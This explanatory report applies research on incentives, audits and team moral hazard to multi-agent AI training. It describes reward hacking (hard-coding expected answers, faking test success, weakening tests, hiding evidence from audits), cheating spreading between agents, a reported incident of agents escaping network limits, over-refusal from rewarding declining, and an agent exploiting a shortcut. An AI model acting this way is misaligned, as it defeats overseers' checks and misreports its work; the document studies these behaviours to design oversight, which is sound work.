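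Evidence from firms that changed their incentive schemes suggests that thresholds can waste effort. Sales at one Fortune 500 company rose by $1 million a month after it removed its sales quotas, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a much larger trial, at 294 car dealerships, that changed only when bonuses were paid. Some dealerships received their bonuses in advance and had to return the money if they missed their targets. Paying in advance cut sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months. The fall came from the group of car models with the smaller bonus, according to Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024). The researchers attribute it to a stronger incentive to game the targets. Dealers may have protected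 the larger bonus at the expense of the smaller one.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Employees at Wells Fargo, an American bank, raised their sales figures by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised, according to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016). Only about 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, according to CFPB's order against the bank (2016), so most of these customers had no unexpected charge to alert them. The bank later agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that its top retail managers had known of these practices as early as 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

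The independent directors of Wells Fargo's board commissioned the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. Branch staff had to meet minimum targets before they earned any bonus, and the bonus then rose in steps. In early 2012, about 9 sales a day earned $250 for the quarter, 11 earned $500 and 13 earned $800. Each January, the bank set higher daily targets, and staff often held back accounts opened in December to count them in January.

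The bank measured the quality of new accounts by the share into which customers paid more than a token sum, because an account that stays empty is probably one that nobody wanted. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if the share fell below 85%. The head of the Arizona region told one district manager to keep branches above a guideline of 87.5%, but discouraged aiming for 100%, warning of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded.

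Staff also faked the quality measure. They moved a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, or briefly deposited their own, which the bank called simulated funding. Some entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain. At one branch, at least 192 customers' numbers were deleted as a result. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) lists falsified data and invented customers among the common forms of gaming across several industries.

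Bonuses were probably not the main cause. The investigators read 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or had resigned over misconduct, and found that these employees often mentioned pressure to sell but seldom bonuses. The records were not a random sample, and the directors acknowledge that such explanations may be self-serving, but the size of the bonuses supports them. Going from 11 to 13 sales a day earned an extra $300 a quarter, or about $5 per working day, while staff who missed their goals risked humiliation or dismissal. The CFPB put more weight on pay, and without a comparison group nobody can separate its effect from that of pressure. A principal who calculates reward strength from the bonus alone will miss the effect of deciding who stays and who gets promoted, which for AI agents corresponds to selection.

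The gaming also raised later targets. The bank based each year's goals on the previous year's sales, including the accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open still more of them to show growth. Senior managers were reassured that the bank dismissed only about 1% of its staff each year for sales misconduct, but that figure included only the people the bank had caught.

### Cases in which other work did not suffer

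Many studies have found that paying for measured work does little or no harm to unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues review this evidence and suggest that some of these results occur because workers behave differently when their employer can see the unrewarded output, even if it does not affect their pay. Hossain and List had earlier paid bonuses for quantity at one of the same Chinese factories, on jobs where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

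Some employers make workers pay for poor quality. Lazear found large gains from paying windscreen fitters by the piece, but the fitters had to replace any faulty installation at their own cost. Because the scheme also rewarded quality, its success is weak evidence of what happens when pay ignores quality.

Hong and colleagues also cite two trials in which teachers earned bonuses for their pupils' results, one by Muralidharan and Sundararaman in India and one by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer in Kenya. In both, pupils did better on the rewarded measures and no worse on the unrewarded ones. In India, pupils also improved in subjects that carried no bonus, which suggests that better teaching in one subject helped with the others. In Kenya, by contrast, scores rose only on the exams tied to the bonuses, and teachers held more exam preparation sessions, so much of the gain may have been exam technique.

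### Conditions that encourage gaming

Four conditions help explain why some of these schemes went wrong and others did not: competition between tasks, thresholds and deadlines, a metric that people can improve without doing the work, and unrewarded output that nobody sees. None of the studies involved AI agents, so the points below about the author, tester and reviewer are inferred from studies of people.

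The reviewer resembles the hourly factory workers when its tasks compete, as when quick approval and the search for security holes use the same tokens, and is closer to the Indian teachers when its tasks help each other. The contrast between hourly and piece-rate workers also suggests that the company could wrongly conclude that rewarding passed tests is harmless. If it rents a model whose developer has already trained it hard to pass tests, and then adds a stated bonus for passing them, security may hardly change, because the earlier training has already displaced much of the work on it. A fairer comparison would include a model with little or no such training.

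Thresholds magnify the gain from a small manipulation. Suppose that the author agent makes eight attempts at a job and passes 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 89 and 90% of the tests. The last two attempts are identical except that in the final one the agent got one more test to pass by copying the expected answer into the code. The training formula for A, which compares each attempt's reward with the group average, then gives these results:

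| Reward | A for the honest 89% | A for the manipulated 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass rate itself | +1.17 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 for at least 90%, otherwise 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 3.02 |

The threshold makes the advantage of cheating about 30 times larger and causes training to discourage the honest attempt that came close. A threshold is still reasonable where the work's value jumps at the same point, as when the company cannot release a change that fails a required test. Elsewhere, rewarding each passed test avoids the problem, much as a constant commission rate would have removed the software salespeople's reason to shift deals between quarters.

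Deadlines would probably work differently in an AI team. If the time score drops to zero after an hour, the reviewer has a reason to approve the work at minute 59, regardless of what it has found. An agent would benefit from holding work back for a better period, as bank staff did in December, only if its rewards or records carry over from one job to the next. An agent that manages a backlog of tasks over several weeks could gain a good deal this way, especially if the company raises the target each time the team meets it.

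A coordinator rewarded for reaching a threshold may adjust the targets it sets for others to help itself reach it. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) examined sales managers at 244 firms who could adjust their subordinates' quotas and decide whom to keep. Among poor performers, the managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13 to 15% of these decisions. If the software team's coordinator earned a bonus when all its workers met their targets, it might assign the tester an easy target or keep a weak reviewer that approves everything.

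An agent can manipulate a metric more easily if it controls the data behind it. The agent that writes the code can raise its pass rate without fixing anything if it can edit the tests, and the tester can raise the rate by writing easy tests. Adding a quality measure helps only if it is harder to fake than the original metric. A common choice is test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. But the tester could raise coverage with tests that run every line and never check whether the result is correct. A minimum of 85% coverage might also lead the tester to stop at 85%, even if the remaining code handles passwords.

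Visibility is the condition least certain to transfer to AI agents. Hong and colleagues advise employers to observe work even when they cannot pay for it, and perhaps to publicise the results. The company could record which files the reviewer opened and tell it that a person will read the record. But human workers care about being seen partly because it affects their future pay, promotion and reputation, and a language model that forgets each job has no such career. The company would need to test whether the announcement changes how the reviewer works, and whether the effect lasts through further training in which the record never affects the reward.

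## Detecting when a score is gamed, and auditing it

In the Chinese factories, hidden inspectors revealed how the bonus affected quality. A company that trains language models can similarly score the same outputs twice, once with the score that sets the reward and once with a better score that takes too many resources to use all the time. If the reward score rises much faster than the better one, the agents are probably earning reward for something other than good work.

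### Measuring the gap

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, turn this comparison into numbers. They borrow the word "rent" from economics, where it means income that a firm obtains without producing matching value:

rent = cheap score − better score.

Both scores must be in the same unit, so each one is the number of standard deviations above the average of a fixed set of reference answers. The capture index is the share of an apparent improvement that is rent:

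capture index = 1 − (gain in better score ÷ gain in cheap score).

Suppose training raises the author agent's test score by 2 standard deviations and its score in a thorough expert review by 1.2. Rent has grown by the difference, 0.8, and the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and a value above 1 means the work has got worse. The capture index can be calculated from the test score and a more accurate score, without the list of qualities and weights that Wang and Huang's distortion index requires.

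Wang and colleagues trained small chat models (1 to 2 billion parameters) from the Qwen and Llama families on general user requests. The proxy score came from a reward model of similar size, and the better score was the average of two much larger reward models. They trained each family against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model that were equally accurate.

| Model trained | Reward model | Capture index after 600 steps |
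|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 |

Most of the gaming appeared late in training. In one run, the gaming index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The better score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising, so stopping at step 370 would not have reduced quality. Wang and colleagues credit the drift penalty with preventing the better score from declining.

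Some rent appears even if a model learns no tricks. The proxy and better scores correlated at about 0.71, so a model that only produced more of the answers that already got high proxy scores would gain about 0.71 on the better score for every 1 on the proxy score. That gives an index of about 0.29. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers, with no training, gave values of 0.24 to 0.37. An index near 0.3 is roughly what a score of this accuracy produces without learned exploitation, and only the excess suggests that exploitation occurred. Improving the proxy score also lowers the index. When Wang and colleagues increased the reward model's training data from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000, the average index for picking the best of 64 answers fell from 0.42 to 0.17.

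In software, a stricter test program can serve as the better score. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026) ran each program under two test set-ups. The submitted code could manipulate the ordinary set-up, for example by ending the run early with a signal of success. The strict set-up called the program in isolation and compared the results itself. A program that passes only the ordinary set-up may be cheating, but strict tests sometimes fail honest code for unrelated reasons, so the researchers counted a cheat only if a detector also found a known trick. Because both set-ups used the same test inputs, some models passed the strict one by writing the expected answers into the code. The company's second test therefore needs inputs that the author agent has never seen.

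### Finding out what raises the score

The capture index measures the size of the problem but not its source. To find the source, Wang and colleagues removed one behaviour at a time from the models' answers and rescored them. Suppose an answer gets 1.5 on the proxy score and 0.7 on the better one. Without its bullet points and bold type, it gets 1.2 and 0.7. The rent, which is the gap between the two scores, drops from 0.8 to 0.5, so the formatting accounted for 0.3 of it.

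The eight behaviours tested included formatting, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of further resources. When the Qwen model trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of resources for about 5%. Together, the eight behaviours explained only 6 to 30% of the rent, depending on the pairing. Longer answers were associated with another 14 to 30%, which partly overlaps with formatting. At least half the rent therefore came from other sources, including the content of the answers.

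To examine content, Wang and colleagues asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
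| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics, and models trained with it fabricated almost every time. The starting models already fabricated most of the time, so this reward model mainly reinforced what they already did. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, and models trained with it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of fabricating one. A company that tested only for fabrication would have preferred the Llama reward model and missed that the Llama model trained with it no longer answered questions.

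Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, but neither rewarded such answers, and this fault did not grow. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the faults that a score rewards but not those it merely fails to penalise. The software company should therefore look first for faults that raise the score, such as a missing security check that makes the program run faster. To apply the same removal test, it can, for instance, delete the tests that never check a result and recalculate the coverage figure.

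### How often to audit and how heavily to fine

An audit applies the better score to some outputs and changes the reward accordingly. The economic theory goes back to Gary Becker's analysis of crime in 1968, in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected fine:

expected fine = probability of an audit × severity of the fine.

Suppose gaming the tests gains the author agent 2 points. Auditing 20% of its work with a fine of 20 points and auditing 2% with a fine of 200 both give an expected fine of 4, so either should deter an agent that cares only about its average reward. Audits cost money and a larger fine costs nothing extra, so the theory favours rare audits with severe fines. Human offenders can pay only a limited fine, but *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) points out that a developer who writes the agent's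 training objective can set the fine at any size.

Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on the Qwen model with the Qwen reward model. Unaudited answers received the easier-to-compute score. Audited answers received the better score, minus a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerance. In three of the schemes, the audit probability times the severity of the fine was 1. Two judge models from another family then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

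| Scheme | Share audited | Severity | Judges preferred the trained model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Better score without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |

The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, so it depended on more than the product. Nearly all the improvement came between 2% and 5%, so there is strong evidence against very rare audits but only weak evidence on whether 20% is better than 5%. More frequent audits also expose the model to the better score more often, which improves the model even without fines. At 5%, this effect produced 1.4 points of the 4.3-point gain. The effect is probably larger at 20%, but no run measured it there.

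The rare, severe audits halved the capture index, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the work. The better score hardly changed, so the index fell mainly because the inflated score fell. A company that evaluated its audits by the capture index alone could mistake a less inflated score for better work.

The way models are trained explains much of the departure from Becker's prediction. An agent in the theory knows the expected fine, whereas a model in training learns only from the fines that occur. With eight attempts at each problem and a 2% audit rate, 85% of groups contain no audited attempt. When a severe fine does occur, it dominates the update. Wang and colleagues measured advantages (the numbers called A in the first section) as low as −28.7 with rare audits, compared with −7.5 at the 20% rate.

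They did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. With the division, the size of a fine matters much less, because a huge fine also makes the standard deviation huge. Suppose four of eight attempts are honest and earn 8 points, while the other four game the tests and earn 10 unless an audit imposes a fine. In every row of the next table, the expected fine is 4, so gaming earns 6 on average and should disappear.

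| Share audited | Fine | Average A for gaming, without division | Average A for gaming, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | −1 | +0.89 |
| 20% | 20 | −1 | +0.22 |
| 50% | 8 | −1 | −0.28 |

With the division, training encourages gaming in the first two rows. No fine, however large, would discourage gaming here unless the company audited about a quarter of all attempts. Leaving out the division restores the average effect that Becker's theory assumes, but makes updates more erratic.

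### Random and targeted audits

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, targeting suspicious answers raised the win rate about as much per audit as random audits at 5%, and more than random audits at 20%. The targeted scheme audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama reward model did. The judges preferred the resulting model 73.1% of the time, the best result of any partial audit, but its lead over random audits at 5% was not statistically significant. Targeting also needed more audits. They had set the threshold to catch 5% of answers, but as the model changed, the gap between the two scores exceeded the threshold more often and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.26 percentage points with targeting, 0.28 with random audits at 5%, and 0.08 with random audits at 20%.

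A targeted rule also gives the agent a threshold to stay below. Tax economists use the term bunching when unusually many taxpayers or firms report figures just below the point where tax or enforcement becomes stricter. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and compare the curve with the counts just below it. Suppose the software company audits every change of more than 400 lines. If the curve predicts 100 changes of 380 to 400 lines and the company finds 130, the excess is 30%. Wang and colleagues found an excess of 3.7% just below their threshold with targeted audits and 0.1% with random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the rise in the audit rate shows that the model wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale.

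Targeting audits is riskier still when the targets depend on what the agent reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse a model that states how strongly each part of its input influenced its answer. An auditor checks a part by changing it a few times and seeing how often the answer changes. This estimate is noisy, so even a perfectly honest model loses points. With three trials, it loses about 0.08 points on average for a part that truly changes the answer half the time. If the auditor checks only the parts that the model calls important, a model can avoid both the audits and the loss by reporting no influences. A bonus for each reported influence that the auditor checks instead gives the model a reason to invent influences.

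The remedy is to make a share of the audits independent of the report. Zhang and colleagues show that honest reporting then scores better than reporting nothing, but not that it scores better than every partial understatement. Five commercial models switched almost completely between honest reports and silence when the audit rule changed, though the payoffs were only described in their prompts and not used as training rewards. The reviewer agent could face the same incentive to stay silent. If the company audits only the files that the reviewer flags as risky and deducts points for false alarms, the reviewer scores best by flagging nothing.

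### When audits cannot deter

Gans and Holden give three conditions under which rare random audits would deter an agent that can hide what it did: the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the fine can exceed the reward for the task.

If the author agent gains more from gaming the score than it loses by erasing the evidence, no fine or audit rate will deter every agent. More auditing also gives agents that still game the score a reason to hide it better, so the company may catch a smaller share of them. A low number of detections is therefore poor evidence that agents are behaving well.

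Audits that are rare but carry large fines depend most on the second condition. Suppose that gaming gains 2 points and finding out whether an audit is coming takes away half a point. An agent that checks first, and games the tests only when no audit is coming, expects to gain 2 × (1 − audit rate) − 0.5. The size of the fine doesn't affect this gain, because the agent is never fined. The company would have to audit at least 75% of the work to make checking unprofitable. Choosing which work to audit after the agents have submitted it is much cheaper.

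Gans and Holden trace a July 2026 incident partly to the third condition. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Only a correct answer earned credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. Stopping and getting caught both earned nothing, so a forbidden attempt could only help.

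Giving an agent some credit for stopping makes it more willing to stop, but too much credit can make it stop too often. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found that a single model trained with a positive reward for declining programming problems came to decline nearly all of them.

They also consider who carries out the audits. If the auditor is itself an agent, it has to gain from auditing. Write g for what the worker gains by cheating and d for what it loses when an audit catches it. The auditor earns c for a catch, pays k for each audit and loses a further f for a false alarm. When neither side can do better by changing its behaviour,

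audit rate = g ÷ d,

honest share of the work = (c − k) ÷ (c + f).

With g = 2, d = 10, c = 5 and k = f = 1, the auditor checks 20% of the work and 67% of it is honest. Doubling the worker's penalty (d) to 20 halves the audit rate but leaves the honest share at 67%, because the auditor checks less often until cheating is as attractive as before. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch (c) from 5 to 19 increases the honest share to 90%.

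Agents in training won't necessarily settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code or declined, and another tried to write a test that would expose a mistake. After each round, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes based on how well its earlier choices had worked. The share of problems with a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% under two fixed schemes. Each method had only one training run. On a second benchmark, wrong answers were a third less common than under a fixed scheme, partly because the model declined more often, and it also solved fewer problems overall. If the company sets a fixed random audit rate and runs the checks itself, the rate does not depend on an auditor's incentives.

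### How cheating spreads through a team

An audit changes the reward of the agent that gamed the score, but teammates may already have read the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what agents do after reading such work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The models' weights never changed, so every effect came from what the agents read. The following rates come from several experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

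| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw the results still cheated. An accepted cheat signals to teammates that the system tolerates cheating, and it gives them working code that passes the faulty test. Rejecting the cheat removes that signal, but teammates can still see the code.

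Agents in teams also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence states how code is scored, which was enough to start the cheating without any training.

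Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

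Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, whereas seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Hu and colleagues found a different ordering with other models and other tricks. After seeing 3 to 10 programs from an agent that had learned to cheat in training, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 52 to 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a second agent's cruder trick in only 15 to 19% of its submissions. A company therefore can't judge a model by its developer and has to test the model it uses with the kinds of cheating that its own checks would miss.

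For the software team, the company has to catch cheats and also keep the cheating code out of teammates' view. Random audits of 5% of the work may restrain gaming over a long training run, but within a single job they leave 95% of cheats in the shared record, marked as accepted. The company should therefore run hidden tests before any work enters the record and store rejected code where only human investigators can read it. Vaid recommends hidden tests before acceptance but did not test removing rejected cheats, so the argument for removal is based on the finding that agents rarely cheated when their record was clean.

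Removing the cheats may not be enough if the record shows a string of failed honest attempts. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. The team also needs an explanation of the failures. In small teams with one unlabelled cheat on display, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 after two messages. The warning has to come early, because 82% of agents cheated despite it when the system had already accepted the cheat.

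Agents that have seen a cheat accepted remain a risk. When given a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the company can remove most of the effect by restarting the exposed agents.

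## Rewarding the team's joint result, and when agents shirk

Hidden tests and audits can show how good a finished software change is, but not always which agent made it good or bad. If the company has only a single number for the combined work of the change's author, tester and reviewer, it has to reward them as a team. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) explains why people shirk under such a reward when they must divide what they produce among themselves.

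### Equal shares of a joint output

Suppose four agents share a job. Each chooses an effort a, which costs it ½a², and the value of the output is the sum of the four efforts. The marginal value of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is a, so the efficient effort is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each receives a quarter of what it adds and chooses an effort of 0.25. With n agents, effort falls to 1/n of the efficient level.

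| | Efficient effort | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per agent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost of effort | 2 | 0.125 |
| Net gain | 2 | 0.875 |

If all four agents worked at the efficient level, each would have a net gain of 0.5 instead of 0.22. But an agent that alone raised its effort to 1 would receive only 0.19 more, at an extra cost of 0.47. The exact fraction 1/n depends on the cost formula, but effort falls below the efficient level under any cost that rises smoothly and ever more steeply.

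Unequal shares do not solve the problem. An agent works efficiently only if it keeps all the extra output it creates, and four agents cannot all keep the same extra unit. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out a proof that also covers more elaborate rules, such as fining the agents when output falls short. The principal sees only the total, so it cannot tell who caused a shortfall, and any deterrent must apply to every agent. Suppose one agent cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9. It saves 0.095, and output falls by 0.1. To deter every agent from doing this, the rule must take at least 0.095 from each of the four, or 0.38 in total. But the team has only 0.1 less to hand out, so a rule that pays out exactly the output must give the other 0.28 back to the agents, and at least one of them then loses too little to be deterred.

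An outsider can fix this by absorbing the difference. In Border's version, each agent receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. If the payment is 0.9 for an output of at least 4, an agent that works keeps 0.4 after its costs, and an agent that shirks gets nothing for the effort it still makes. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.4 of the output. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal and argued that it gives firms with some separation between owners and workers an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

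The example shows three weaknesses in the rule. A team in which nobody works is also stable, because an agent working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn its 0.9. So is a team in which two agents work at 1.3 and two at only 0.7, since the total is still 4 and any agent that cut back would lose its payment. The outsider also has a reason to want the team to fail, since it keeps 3.9 if the team just misses the target but only 0.4 if the team succeeds.

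*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found an exception to Holmstrom's result. If the agents dislike risk, a contract can sometimes produce efficient effort by paying out the whole output but punishing all but one of them when output is low. This is of little use for AI agents, because risk aversion mostly doesn't apply to them.

### When the reward is only a number

A company that trains its agents doesn't have to balance a budget, so all four agents can receive the whole team score. Each agent then gains 1 for every unit of output it adds, so its incentive is no longer diluted. Even a quarter share does no harm when the team result is the only term in the reward, because standardising the rewards cancels the factor of four. Holmstrom's problem applies in full only if the company hires outside agents that pay for their own computing and splits a real fee among them.

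An agent's share of the team score still matters when that agent alone loses reward by doing the work. Suppose a careful reading by the reviewer raises the team score by 0.24 on average, and the company deducts 0.1 from the reviewer's reward for the tokens used. A reviewer rewarded with the whole team score gains by reading carefully, but one rewarded with a third of it gains only 0.08, less than the deduction, and does better to skim. One remedy is to charge tokens to the team, as Jha and colleagues did, so that each agent bears the same share of the charge as it receives of the benefit. An agent can also lose reward less visibly, when it is rewarded for a task of its own and has to put that task aside to help.

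The other problem is noise. If the team score is the sum of n independent contributions, each with variance σ², the covariance between one contribution and the total is σ², and the standard deviation of the total is √n × σ. The correlation between an agent's own contribution and the team score is therefore

σ² ÷ (σ × √n × σ) = 1/√n.

That is 0.5 for four agents, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. Suppose the reviewer reads carefully in four of eight attempts and skims in the other four, and that careful reading raises its contribution by one standard deviation. The table gives the chance that the four skimming attempts have the higher average score, so that training pushes the reviewer towards skimming. It assumes normally distributed noise.

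| Agents contributing to the score | Chance of a push in the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 100 | 44% |

This noise doesn't train agents to shirk, because the errors cancel out over many attempts. But the number of attempts agents need to learn that careful reading raises their reward grows in proportion to n, and a habit of skimming can survive until then. If all the agents run on the same weights and face the same choice, each attempt contains n examples of that choice, which offsets the extra noise. The number of attempts then need not grow with n, although each one still requires running n agents. Sharing weights helps less when the agents have separate roles and only one of them reviews. Dividing the joint score among the agents is the more general remedy.

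For human teams, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output. They report that American survey data on workers fit this result.

### Language models that pay to help a teammate

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether an agent will help when it alone bears the cost. In the basic game, two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one of them is secretly unsafe. An agent cannot find the unsafe option in its own case, though its teammate can. The game has three steps:

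1. Each agent either answers a simple question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in its teammate's case. Malenfant calls this a query.
2. An agent that has made a query can post an anonymous warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent picks an option. The best safe option earns it 0.15, and if both agents pick correctly, each receives another 0.50.

If agents pass on what they learn, heed warnings and choose wrongly without one, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

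| | Teammate queries | Teammate answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The agents do best when both query. Neither gains by switching alone, whether both are querying or both are answering their own questions. With team success worth 1 point, split equally between them, an agent gains by querying only if the chance that its teammate also queries is above 90%. If a company gave each agent the whole point, that threshold would fall to 45%, but two agents that expected no help from each other would still not query.

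To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the teammate with a script that always helped, so that a query guaranteed team success and an answer to the agent's own question guaranteed failure. The experiment then varied the cost of a query and the agent's share of the 1 point. Since a query means giving up 0.35 and paying the cost, it benefits the agent only when

share > 0.35 + query cost.

Five models made 3,015 decisions each. The prompts displayed the payoffs.

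| Model | Queried when its share was 0.05 below the boundary | Queried when 0.05 above | Queried across all cases below the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly as Holmstrom's theory predicts. They switched at shares that were on average within 0.013 and 0.024 of the boundary, respectively. Malenfant also counts Claude Opus 4.8 as following the boundary, with an average error of 0.030, but that describes only its choices close to the boundary. Opus helped more often when helping cost it more. Muse Spark 1.1 responded to the share but usually helped even when helping lowered its payoff, and Claude Fable 5 nearly always did. Every model answered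 at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference. In its written reasons, Fable typically acknowledged that the selfish choice paid slightly more and then put its teammate's safety first.

Generosity towards a scripted teammate did not predict cooperation in the full game. At the usual query cost of 0.10, Fable queried only 27% of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost. Sol showed the opposite pattern, still querying 70% of the time at a query cost of 0.30, even though an agent would earn 0.15 more by answering its own question if its teammate queried. The scripted prompts set the agent's two payoffs side by side and made the harm to the teammate certain, which may have increased both Sol's selfishness and Fable's concern for safety. Some failures in the full game came from formatting errors rather than shirking,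 as Muse followed the required answer format in only 44% of cases.

Larger groups hurt Opus much more than Sol. Opus queried 90% of the time in pairs but 15% in groups of ten, and its groups of six or more never succeeded. Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten. Those groups succeeded 69% of the time, about what you would expect from ten agents that are each right 96% of the time. Success required every agent to choose correctly, so in a group of ten, querying is worthwhile only if each of the other nine agents is about 99% likely to query too. An agent with modest doubts about its teammates therefore has good reason to stop querying. Dilution cannot explain the fall for Opus, because Malenfant kept each agent's reward for team success at 0.50. A company can reduce shirking that comes from doubts about teammates by giving partial credit for partial success, or by splitting a large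 team into smaller ones that are each rewarded for their own result.

### High team scores without any help

The payoffs in these experiments were stated scores. Malenfant also optimised the agents' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reads scored records of its own attempts and proposes better instructions. For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while it queried at only 0.3% of opportunities, down from 51.1%.

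Muse had found a shortcut in the cases used for optimisation, where the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. None of the agents' instructions mentioned this, but three separate optimisation runs produced the same rule, which was to avoid the option with the highest value and take the next one. Agents that used the rule could earn 1.00 each, since they kept the reward for their own questions and had no query charges deducted, compared with 0.55 for agents that helped each other.

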